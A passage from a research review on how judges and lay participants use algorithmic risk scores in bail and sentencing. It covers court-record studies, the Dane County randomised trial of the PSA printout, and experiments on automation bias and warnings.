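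The tool was a simple points system like the PSA. When the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95 per cent.

An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants at random. A judge does worse than the lottery only if the people they detain are, on average, safer than those they release. The 69 per cent estimate is much less certain than the others. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved it, is 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 90 per cent figure.

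Releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate but raised the number of people who missed court or had a new arrest. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released, or about 13 people, missed court or had a new arrest. If the court had released all 100, an estimated 14.7 per cent, or about 15 people, would have done so. The rate would have been lower because many of the extra people released were low-risk.

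The judges also had very little information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant or either lawyer. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the defendant appeared by video from jail. The prosecutor almost never attended, and public defenders said little. Judges in courts where both sides argue about release may learn things that would improve their overrides, so 90 per cent is a poor guide to how often judges fail elsewhere.

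*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute RAND, points the same way. When the tool recommended release, 15 per cent of judges agreed less than 40 per cent of the time and 22 per cent agreed more than 70 per cent of the time. Judges who followed the tool at a high rate released more than three times as many people as those who followed it at a low rate, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups had the same recidivism rate. This comparison counts everyone assigned to a judge, including those detained, so it largely avoids the selective labels problem, provided that the two groups of judges saw similar defendants.

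Anwar and colleagues also found that judges often departed from the tool because they penalised criminal history and the grade of the charge more heavily than it did. The grade of the charge may be new information, since some tools ignore it. But nearly every tool already includes criminal history, so a judge who detains someone for a long record may be counting that record twice.

### What the better judges did differently

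The gap between better and worse judges in the mid-Atlantic city persisted over time, so it was not just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found a correlation of 0.64 between performance in the two halves, after allowing for statistical noise.

Still, even with about 600 cases per judge on average, they could not say with confidence which judges beat the tool. Instead, they separated the judges who were very likely worse than the tool from all the others. I will call these groups the weaker and the stronger judges.

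The stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the tool's, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher. A court that graded its own judges this way would need years of cases, and the results would still be uncertain.

A judge's background explained little. Years of experience, a law degree, time as a prosecutor, gender, race, political affiliation and how often the judge overrode the tool made no detectable difference. Former police officers were 25 points less likely to be in the stronger group, but that result was barely statistically significant, and with eight characteristics tested, chance could easily have produced it. Experience may teach judges little without feedback. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about released defendants who later missed court or reoffended, though they did not test the idea.

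The two groups used the tool's own inputs in almost the same way. They overrode the tool at similar rates and at similar points on the scale. Both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release people on probation or parole than others with the same score, although the score already accounted for that status.

To find out why the groups differed, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the tool's inputs alone. The predicted decisions for both groups led to nearly identical misconduct rates, slightly worse than the tool's. The stronger judges' actual decisions did better than their predicted ones, while the weaker judges' did worse. This suggests that the stronger judges gained from private information, while the weaker judges' attempts to use it mostly added noise.

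Some of that information was in the written report. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, even though neither fact was very informative about risk. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult and people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though both facts predicted misconduct.

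But these details explain only a small part of the five-point gap between the groups. Adding them to the model raised the weaker judges' predicted misconduct by about 0.3 points and barely changed the figure for the stronger ones. Most of what the stronger judges noticed is still unidentified, so it is hard to teach.

Stronger and weaker judges also reacted differently after hearing the case of a person arrested for a homicide, rape or similar crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly moved. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. The drop was mainly among people whom the tool recommended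 releasing, and misconduct did not detectably fall. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

Weaker judges also demanded money bail more often, while stronger judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with a victim. If supervision or treatment helps people stay out of trouble, some of the stronger judges' advantage may have come from these conditions rather than from better predictions.

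### Overrides that serve another aim

A judge may accept a tool's prediction and still override it to pursue another goal. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, but Angelova and colleagues checked whether several other goals could explain the overrides. They weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, in case the weaker judges cared mainly about serious crime and tolerated missed hearings, and 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the tool. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the tool, but the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, which suggests that the weaker judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness.

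These checks rule out the simplest alternatives, but they might not reveal a judge who released sick people or parents of young children out of compassion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that makes weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimates that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. That figure is a minimum and comes from different data, so it does not contradict the 90 per cent figure, but it shows how much such estimates depend on what researchers assume about judges' aims.

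Sentencing makes the problem harder because judges may legitimately consider punishment and blame as well as risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies a tool that Virginia introduced for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The state wanted the 25 per cent with the lowest risk to avoid prison or jail, or at least to spend less time there. If a person scored below a cut-off, an official ticked a box on the front of the sentencing worksheet to recommend an alternative punishment.

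In their earlier working paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that the recommendation affected sentencing. People just below the cut-off were almost identical in risk to those just above it, but they were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. However, fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one. Overall incarceration for this group did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

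Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long been lenient with them because they consider them less to blame. After Virginia adopted the tool, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 percentage points. A recommendation to imprison a 20-year-old can therefore be based on an accurate forecast and still be the wrong sentence, and an audit that measured only reoffending would count the judge's leniency as an error.

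Some departures in Virginia are harder to justify. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, racial disparities in sentencing grew, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. That looks like selective adherence, although the data cannot show what the judges believed. Most felony convictions in Virginia also come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence, so some of what the study counts as judicial discretion is prosecutors' discretion.

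### Recommendations as cover for the judge

A recommendation can change decisions even when it adds no information about risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this in Kentucky, where pretrial officers described each case to a judge by telephone. The officers already had a tool that rated defendants as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, but the scoring stayed the same. Judges could still set money bail if they gave a reason, even one as short as "flight risk".

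Across about 131,000 cases, the share of decisions that did not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants started at 31 per cent and rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. The recommendation may not account for the whole increase, because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored.

Albright therefore looked at people close to the line between moderate and high risk, which fell between scores of 13 and 14. Being rated moderate instead of high raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points before the law and by 12.7 percentage points after it. Most of the difference must come from the recommendation, since the labels and the scoring had not changed. After allowing for judges who had not been using the risk levels, Albright estimated that the recommendation increased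 decisions to release people near the line without money bail by 30 to 40 per cent.

Her explanation is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever wrote it. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit judges who respected the legislature's wishes or preferred not to give a reason. They also don't show whether the decisions became more accurate, because the study measured what judges decided, not how defendants behaved afterwards.

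Judges may follow a tool for reasons other than automation bias. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a recommendation as a default that decision-makers have a disincentive to depart from. A judge may therefore know that a recommendation is wrong and follow it anyway. Training that judge to recognise errors would not help much, because the judge already recognises the error but is deterred from acting on it.

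Elections offer a test of whether public pressure improves oversight. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates changed little. The judges' knowledge and the tool presumably stayed the same in those few weeks, but releasing the wrong person became riskier for them personally. Albright points out that the same concern could explain why judges become harsher after a shocking case, in which case they would be partly protecting themselves, not only failing to ignore irrelevant news.

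### Whether judges rely on the tools too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on risk tools. Judges often override recommendations, and the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In Virginia, the tool's influence appeared to shrink over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were gradually handing their decisions over to it. They also rely on a randomised trial in Wisconsin that found no significant effect on errors.

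This is good evidence against the fear that judges approve whatever the software recommends. It is weaker evidence against automation bias, which concerns how judges treat wrong recommendations. Suppose 20 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and a judge overrides 18 of the 100 at random. The judge would look independent but would catch only three or four of the wrong recommendations, miss about 16, and override 14 or 15 good ones.

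The review has limits, most of which it acknowledges. Its search for studies was selective, and the better studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States. It also calls for more research that follows judges over time. It does not cite Albright's study, which found a larger effect on decisions than the review's general conclusion suggests.

To detect automation bias in court records, researchers would need cases in which the judge had clear evidence that a recommendation was wrong. The records often lack that evidence. Kentucky's, for example, include the defendant's risk level and the judge's decision, but not what the pretrial officer told the judge by phone.

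## A randomised trial of risk scores in a Wisconsin court

Court records also don't show what a judge would have decided without the tool. To find out, Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 in which the official who set bail saw the PSA's results in a random half of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite this trial in their review.

### What the commissioner saw

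*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. If the number was even, staff printed the PSA's results and gave copies to both lawyers and to the commissioner, the court official who holds first hearings in Dane County. If the number was odd, the software blocked printing.

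The printout listed the two scores, the violence flag, the facts behind them and a recommendation from the county's own grid. Without it, the commissioner still had the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and he could look up court records on a computer. Hearings usually lasted three to seven minutes, and a prosecutor and a public defender spoke whether or not he had the printout. The trial therefore measured what the printout added to a fairly well-informed decision.

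One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the vast majority of cases. The team that set up the tool had trained the county's commissioners, and Hanson read the printout with some care, starting with the missed-court score and any recent missed hearings, then pending cases, then the new-arrest score. He paid little attention to the violence flag because he doubted that it distinguished well between higher-risk and lower-risk people, and the Multnomah County audit later supported him. He also gave less weight to the recommendation, which he suspected came from a local debate about community standards. He had most of the abilities that Article 14 of the AI Act lists, including the freedom to disagree with the tool.

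His main choice was between a signature bond, which releases a person on a promise to return, and cash bail, which the person must pay before leaving jail. The county did not use Wisconsin's procedure for holding someone without bail because it was too burdensome, so setting a high cash bail was the practical way to detain someone. This choice did not always determine who was detained, because some people paid cash bail and went home, and some with signature bonds stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold.

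The researchers recorded missed hearings, new arrests, new arrests for violence and days in jail. The main analysis of accuracy covers 1,891 cases from the trial's first year, with a year of follow-up. It includes only each person's first arrest in the study, because a commissioner who had seen someone's printout once might remember it the next time. Of these cases, 943 had no printout and 948 had one.

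### Comparing decisions when some outcomes are missing

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of deciding: the commissioner alone, the commissioner with the printout, and the tool alone, with the court following every recommendation automatically. A decision counts as wrong if it gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested again, or if it imposes cash bail on someone who would have attended court and not been arrested again on a signature bond.

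The selective labels problem applies here too, because nobody knows how people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The invented cases below show how much the researchers can still work out. Each column adds up to 100 people.

| Commissioner's decision | Tool's recommendation | Behaviour on a signature bond | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | Came to court | 45 | 48 |
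| Signature bond | Signature bond | Missed court | 10 | 12 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | Came to court | 15 | 14 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | Missed court | 5 | 1 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | Unknown | 10 | 5 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | Unknown | 15 | 20 |

With the printout, the number of people who missed court after a signature bond fell from 15 to 13, so the commissioner made two fewer mistakes of that kind. The last two rows don't separate out the unnecessary cash bails, but random assignment lets us calculate how their number changed. Apart from chance, the two groups contain the same number of people who would have come to court on a signature bond. Suppose that number is 70. Without the printout, 60 of them got a signature bond, so the other 10 got a cash bail they didn't need. With the printout, 62 got a signature bond, which leaves 8. If the number were 75, unnecessary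 cash bails would fall from 15 to 13. The drop is two either way, so the printout prevented four wrong decisions in all.

The court never let the tool decide by itself, but staff calculated its recommendation in every case, so researchers can see where it differed from the commissioner's decision. In the column without the printout, the recommendation and the decision were both cash bail in 15 cases. These cases do not affect the comparison, because the tool and the commissioner were either both right or both wrong. In another 20 cases, the tool recommended cash bail for someone the commissioner released on a signature bond. Fifteen of those people came to court and 5 did not, so the tool made ten more mistakes than the commissioner.

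The remaining 10 people got cash bail against the tool's recommendation. In the other column, the commissioner gave signature bonds to more of the people the tool considered safe, and 48 of them came to court while 12 missed it, compared with 45 and 10 in this column. On signature bonds, at least 3 of the 10 would therefore have come to court and at least 2 would have missed it. Following the tool automatically would have led to between 4 and 14 more wrong decisions per 100 than the commissioner made alone. Unnecessary cash bails would have risen by between 7 and 12, while missed hearings could have risen or fallen.

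### What the trial found

In the real cases, the commissioner's decision matched the recommendation 69.9 per cent of the time without the printout and 75.5 per cent with it. The difference has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The commissioner would have reached most of the matching decisions without the printout, so an agreement rate of 75 per cent in ordinary court records would not by itself show deference. About a quarter of people in each group got cash bail, so the printout affected who got it more than how many did.

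Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the number of wrong decisions, or in either kind of mistake, for missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests. They also found no clear sign that the commissioner's overrides became more accurate. The estimates are fairly precise, so a large improvement is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

The tool recommended cash bail for about 36 per cent of people. Following it automatically would have produced significantly more unnecessary cash bail on all three outcomes, especially for non-white people. For women and white people, the difference was not statistically significant for missed hearings or for new arrests in general.

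Whether the tool was worse than the commissioner overall depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a missed hearing or a violent arrest. For missed hearings, the commissioner was clearly better only if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed hearing. For violent arrests, the threshold was 0.35. The tool was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tested, from 0.01 to 100.

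The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between the two kinds of bond. It too would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner did. Current models are far more capable, so this result may not apply to them.

The printout may have helped in some cases and hurt in others, so Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a rule about when to show it, using new arrests as the outcome. The best rule they found was to show it only for people with fairly high scores and a violence flag, which would have prevented about one wrong decision in 100.

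### An earlier analysis with stronger assumptions

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) had already studied the same 1,891 cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, and had also asked whether bail would have changed what each person did. They estimated that 67 per cent of people would come to court on a signature bond, 13 per cent would come only if the commissioner set cash bail, and 20 per cent would miss court whatever he decided. On these figures, about three in five of the people who would miss court on a signature bond would also miss it on cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues still count cash bail as a correct decision for these people.

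To get these estimates, Imai and colleagues had to assume that the data included everything that influenced both the commissioner's decision and the person's later behaviour. This is doubtful, because defence lawyers sometimes told him about the person's job or family, which the data leave out. The researchers tested how much it would matter if this assumption were wrong and got broadly similar results, though these were very uncertain for women.

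They too found little overall effect. They found hints that the printout led to more signature bonds for women at every level of risk and to stricter decisions for riskier men, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes, but no clear effect on racial differences. The recommendations also looked too severe unless a missed hearing or new arrest was much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision.

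The underlying data changed between the two papers. The share of people who missed court was 29 per cent in the earlier paper and 18 per cent in the later one. This revision is large and both papers depend on the outcome, but their main conclusions agree.

### Why the printout made so little difference

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the full trial. Signature bonds went to 45 per cent of people with a new-arrest score of 5 in the printout group and 58 per cent in the other group. But among all people in the trial, 28 per cent of the printout group and 27 per cent of the other group had a new arrest, a difference that chance could easily explain. There was also no detectable difference in missed hearings, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

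The commissioner's decisions differed between the two groups, so he clearly didn't ignore the printout. Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied less from case to case when he had it. He may have used it to be more consistent, which defendants could value even if his accuracy stayed the same.

It is harder to tell whether he filtered the advice well. If he had followed mainly the sound recommendations, he should have made fewer mistakes, but the trial detected no reduction. He may still have rejected bad advice that a less careful commissioner would have accepted, though the trial had no such commissioner to compare him with.

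The best-supported explanation is that the tool added little to what he already knew. Danser and colleagues found that people with higher missed-court scores were only modestly more likely to miss court, so even a skilled reader could not have learned much from the score. They offer this as a best guess, and their other guess is that bail itself did little. By their estimate, only about 5 per cent of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not under a stricter decision. A weak effect of bail could explain why missed hearings and arrests did not fall, but not why accuracy failed to improve, because Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision only by how the person would behave on a signature bond.

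Hanson thought the tool had improved his decisions. Before any results were available, he told the researchers he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed hearings, arrests or time in jail. Even a trained, attentive and sceptical overseer may be unable to tell from experience whether a tool helps. The trial varied only the printout, not his training, his authority or the length of hearings, so it cannot show whether more of any of these would have improved his decisions.

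### Whether the design affected the result

The analyses of accuracy assume that showing the printout in one case does not change decisions in others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, question this. A judge who sees scores in only half of cases may give them little weight, so as to treat everyone alike, but might rely on them more if they were always there. In a simple version of their model, the chance that a judge follows the tool after initially disagreeing with it is

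*J* = *b* + *a* × (share of earlier cases with a printout)

where *b* is the judge's starting responsiveness and *a* is how much it grows with exposure. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.4. A judge who gets the printout in half of cases follows the tool in 40 per cent of disagreements, and one who always gets it follows the tool in 60 per cent. If the tool would demand cash bail from 10 more people in 100 than the judge would, the trial would measure 4 extra cash bails per 100 cases, while full use would produce 6.

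A trial that shows the tool in only half of cases could also overstate its effect, because a judge who sees too many high-risk scores may start to discount them.

Imai and colleagues tested whether the printout in one case affected decisions in later cases and found no significant effect. But their test reshuffled the order of cases while keeping the share with a printout at about half, so, as Raji and Liu point out, it could not detect an effect of the share itself. Raji and Liu's own evidence comes from simulations that added invented judges to the Dane County data, so it shows only that such an effect could matter.

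Hanson told the researchers that as he got to know the PSA, he could partly guess the scores in cases without a printout. If so, the tool was influencing his decisions in both groups of cases, and the measured difference between them would be smaller than the tool's actual effect.

Raji and Liu's remedy is to vary the share of cases with a printout from judge to judge, which was hardly possible when one commissioner heard nearly every case. Dane County later moved to full use. According to a county memo, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, staff would print the results for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The change came four years before the summary of the final results and left no comparison group for measuring the effect of constant exposure.

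### How this fits with the court records

Most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than the tool, whereas in Dane County the tool alone would have been harsher than the commissioner and no more accurate. These findings can both be correct, partly because the researchers set the tool's cut-off differently. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate, so they tested only whether the tool or the judge ranked defendants better. Ben-Michael and colleagues used Dane County's actual grid, which recommended cash bail far more often than the commissioner imposed it. A tool could rank defendants better than a judge and still lead to more unnecessary cash bail if the local grid is too strict.

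The judges and the hearings also differed. Hanson may be one of the minority of judges who do better than a tool. He also heard from lawyers on both sides before deciding, which the mid-Atlantic judges generally did not.

The trial's main result was that the printout did not improve accuracy, but the trial addressed a different question from the court-record study. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool can predict better than judges and still fail to improve their decisions when they use it as advice. The printout raised Hanson's agreement with the PSA by only about 6 cases in 100, so it could have improved his accuracy only slightly even if the PSA had been much better than he was at ranking defendants.

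## Experiments on how people follow algorithmic advice

In a real court, nobody can be certain which recommendations to detain were wrong. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by using old cases with known outcomes, or advice that researchers have made wrong on purpose. The researchers then count how often people follow the advice. They can also change one thing at a time, such as a warning or a reward. Most of the participants are members of the public who take part online, so the results are better evidence of how people in general use a score than of how a trained judge does.

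### Better with the tool, but worse than the tool

For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read profiles of 25 real defendants whom courts had released before trial and estimated, in steps of 10 per cent, the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Just over half also saw the estimate from a risk tool, which the researchers had built to resemble those in use. The tool's AUC was 0.67, close to the PSA's in Multnomah County.

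Participants earned a bonus for accuracy. The reward for each estimate was

reward = 1 − (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the estimated risk and *o* is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 if not. Someone who answered 30 per cent would earn 0.91 if the defendant stayed out of trouble and 0.51 if not. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of trouble-free defendants whom the predictor rated as likely to fail, with the cut-off at 50 per cent.

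| | Average reward | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the tool | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the tool | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Participants who saw the tool's estimates closed about 59 per cent of the gap in reward between unaided participants and the tool, and about 38 per cent of the gap in false positives. On their own 25 cases, 24 per cent of them did better than the tool and 64 per cent did worse.

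In the data from which Green and Chen drew their cases, 29.8 per cent of defendants missed court or were arrested. If the rate was similar among the profiles in the experiment, a person who answered "30 per cent" for every defendant would have scored about 0.791. The average participant with the tool scored no higher than this, and the tool itself scored only slightly higher.

Participants also assessed their own performance poorly. Those who felt more confident tended to do worse, and participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. They saw only 25 cases, which is too few to judge a tool's accuracy well. But a judge is in a similar position, and the Dane County commissioner also felt sure that the PSA had helped.

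Among the 156 people who described their method, the ten who copied the tool earned the most and the nine who ignored it earned the least. These groups are tiny, but the result is unsurprising because participants had almost no information that the tool lacked. The profiles contained the five facts that the tool used, plus the defendant's race and sex.

### Different responses to black and white defendants

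To measure how far the tool moved people, Green and Chen compared the average estimates for each defendant with and without it:

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

Here *c* is the average estimate of people who did not see the tool, *t* is the average estimate of those who did, and *r* is the tool's own estimate. If people without the tool estimate 30 per cent, the tool estimates 50 per cent and people with the tool estimate 42 per cent, the tool's influence is 0.6. The average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the tool more weight than their own judgement.

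When the tool gave a lower risk than people would have given on their own, its influence was about the same for black and white defendants. When it gave a higher risk, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. But in these cases it raised the estimated risk by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a difference that chance could explain. Green and Chen found a significant difference when they counted every prediction separately, but that method overstates the certainty because it treats many people's views of the same defendant as independent evidence.

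Stronger evidence comes from how often participants departed from the tool's estimate, and in which direction. They went above it in 30 per cent of predictions about black defendants and 22 per cent of those about white defendants, and below it in 29 and 37 per cent respectively. Race did not predict these departures once the researchers controlled for other facts about the case. Participants raised their risk estimates in response to previous arrests, convictions and missed hearings, which the tool had already counted and which were more common among the black defendants.

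Real judges may double-count criminal history in the same way. This is one of the few errors found in this research that a course could plausibly correct, because an overseer can learn which facts the score already includes. Green and Chen did not test whether such teaching works.

### Most people keep their first answer

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 people, most of whom had served on an American jury, to predict whether each of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. Participants read about the defendant and made a prediction. They then saw a computer program's prediction, with a note that the program was right for 68 per cent of defendants, and answered again.

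Participants changed 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6 per cent. Their accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent, but copying the program every time would have raised it to about 68 per cent.

The figure of 7.6 per cent understates how willing participants were to change their answers, because the program agreed with their first answer in 72 per cent of cases and gave them no reason to change it. When it disagreed, they switched to its answer 23 per cent of the time. Overall agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, from 71.7 to 77.3 per cent. The printout in Dane County happened to raise agreement by the same amount.

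Participants did show some discernment. They were more likely to depart from the advice in cases that were close calls for the COMPAS tool, even though nobody told them which cases those were. They were also more willing to accept a prediction that someone would not reoffend than one that they would.

Green and Chen's participants seem to have gained far more from advice, but they gave percentage estimates, while participants in this experiment answered yes or no. Raising an estimate from 20 to 40 per cent is a large change in Green and Chen's experiment, but the same person would still answer "no" in this one. Asking people to answer before they see the advice may also matter, since they may want to defend their first answer. Neither study varied the type of answer or the order, so it is unclear from the results how much each contributed to the difference.

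### Feedback and rewards

Angelova and colleagues suggested telling judges how the people they released had behaved. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested much stronger feedback by telling 20 new participants the true outcome after each of the 50 cases. Their answers were almost the same as those of people who got no feedback. In other groups, whether the early advice was mostly right or mostly wrong made no detectable difference to how often people later changed their answers. A small benefit could easily go undetected in groups of 20, and half an hour spent on 50 cases is very different from years of experience as a judge. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect that feedback alone would teach judges when to override algorithmic advice.

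Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are more optimistic about the effect of feedback. They think it explains why laypeople predicted reoffending fairly well in an earlier experiment by Dressel and Farid, since people in some other studies did worse without it. But the laypeople in that experiment were 62.1 per cent accurate, and Grgić-Hlača's participants came close to that without feedback.

The same team also tested whether higher stakes would make people use advice better. Six groups worked under different rewards, each again with about 20 people except the first. The table gives the accuracy of their final answers, after they had seen the advice. A false positive is a wrong prediction that someone will reoffend, and a false negative is a wrong prediction that someone will not.

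| What participants earned or lost money for | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6% | 35% | 42% |
| Right and wrong answers equally | 59.6% | 40% | 40% |
| Same, with a larger fine for false positives | 61.1% | 30% | 48% |
| Same, with a larger fine for false negatives | 58.4% | 49% | 34% |
| Following the advice, with a large prize for departing from it correctly | 61.3% | 39% | 39% |
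| Following the advice, with a large fine for departing from it wrongly | 64.5% | 30% | 42% |

Paying for accuracy did not make people more accurate or more responsive to advice. The uneven fines changed which mistakes they made. In signal detection terms, response bias shifted but sensitivity barely changed. The judges who followed more recommendations to detain just before elections may have been reacting similarly.

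The last group became more accurate because it followed a tool that predicted better than its members did. The same reward would have made them less accurate if the tool had predicted worse than they did, so a court that pressed its judges to follow the tool would be relying entirely on the tool's accuracy.

Money is only a rough substitute for accountability. A judge who must explain a decision to an appeal court may prepare differently from someone who might lose 20 pence, and these experiments did not ask anyone to justify an answer to another person. They suggest that raising the stakes alone will not give overseers the information they need to spot a wrong score.

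### Written warnings of the kind *Loomis* requires

The warnings that Wisconsin requires beside COMPAS scores do not seem to improve decisions, at least among laypeople. In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača gave 878 Americans with jury experience 50 past cases whose outcomes were known and compared their decisions with and without the court's warnings.

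People who read the warnings changed their estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend, and their confidence changed too. But they did not change their bail decisions or get better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

The researchers then tried to make the warnings more effective, but none of their changes made a material difference. They rewrote the warnings in plain language and added that the predictions were often inaccurate. They showed people the prediction before asking for any decision, in case people were reluctant to change a first answer. They also included more defendants who had committed violent crimes.

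Combining feedback with payment for accuracy had a small effect that chance could explain. People clearly followed the advice less only when the researchers also added strong graphical warnings, but they became less willing to follow it when it was closer to the truth.

These participants rejected the better advice in particular, so the warning seems to have made them worse at telling good advice from bad, which is more harmful than a general increase in caution. A judge has more training than a juror and may read the warnings differently.

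### Whether knowing about AI helps

People who train overseers often assume that those who know more about AI will rely on it more sensibly. In the largest experiment on this question, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed about 9,000 adults in nine countries a series of partly hidden planes and gave them a few seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

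Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from a two-question quiz, how often they said they had heard or read about AI, and their experience of programming and using AI. When the advice came from an AI system, people with the least background switched an estimated 20 per cent of the time, those with some background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. The researchers see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

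If this interpretation is right, a short course on AI could make an overseer more credulous, but the data support it only weakly. The measure counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so people who rarely switched may have been rejecting good advice. There is also little data at the top of the knowledge scale, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly and about three-quarters scored below a third of the maximum. The study did not assign knowledge of AI at random, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways.

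Skill at the task mattered about as much. Each participant practised on five planes before the real rounds, and each plane they identified correctly was associated with a drop of about 1 percentage point in how often they changed their answer on AI advice, or about 5 points between someone who got all five right and someone who got none. In court, the equivalent skill would be knowing how to read a criminal record or what usually makes defendants miss hearings, which a course on AI would not teach.

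More accurate tools may need better overseers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An overseer who almost never sees a mistake has little reason to keep looking for one. To improve on an accurate tool's results, the overseer must also raise fewer false alarms.

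### Trained people compared with the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where students learn about AI and how to make decisions with it. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The cadets knew more about AI. They were more enthusiastic about its benefits, but also more worried about its dangers and more doubtful that it was more accurate than people.

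Cadets switched after 14 per cent of the opinions they received, compared with 23 per cent for the public. The paper's text gives lower rates for both groups, in a similar ratio. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the plane against a guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and that military education may be part of the reason, but say they cannot prove this.

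A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying planes. In the practice rounds, with no time limit, they identified 77 per cent correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, which is hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have more reason to accept a second opinion than people who can recognise the plane, so the cadets might have switched less often even if they had never had a lesson on AI. They also took part three years later, after chatbots had become familiar, and 72 per cent of them were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public group.

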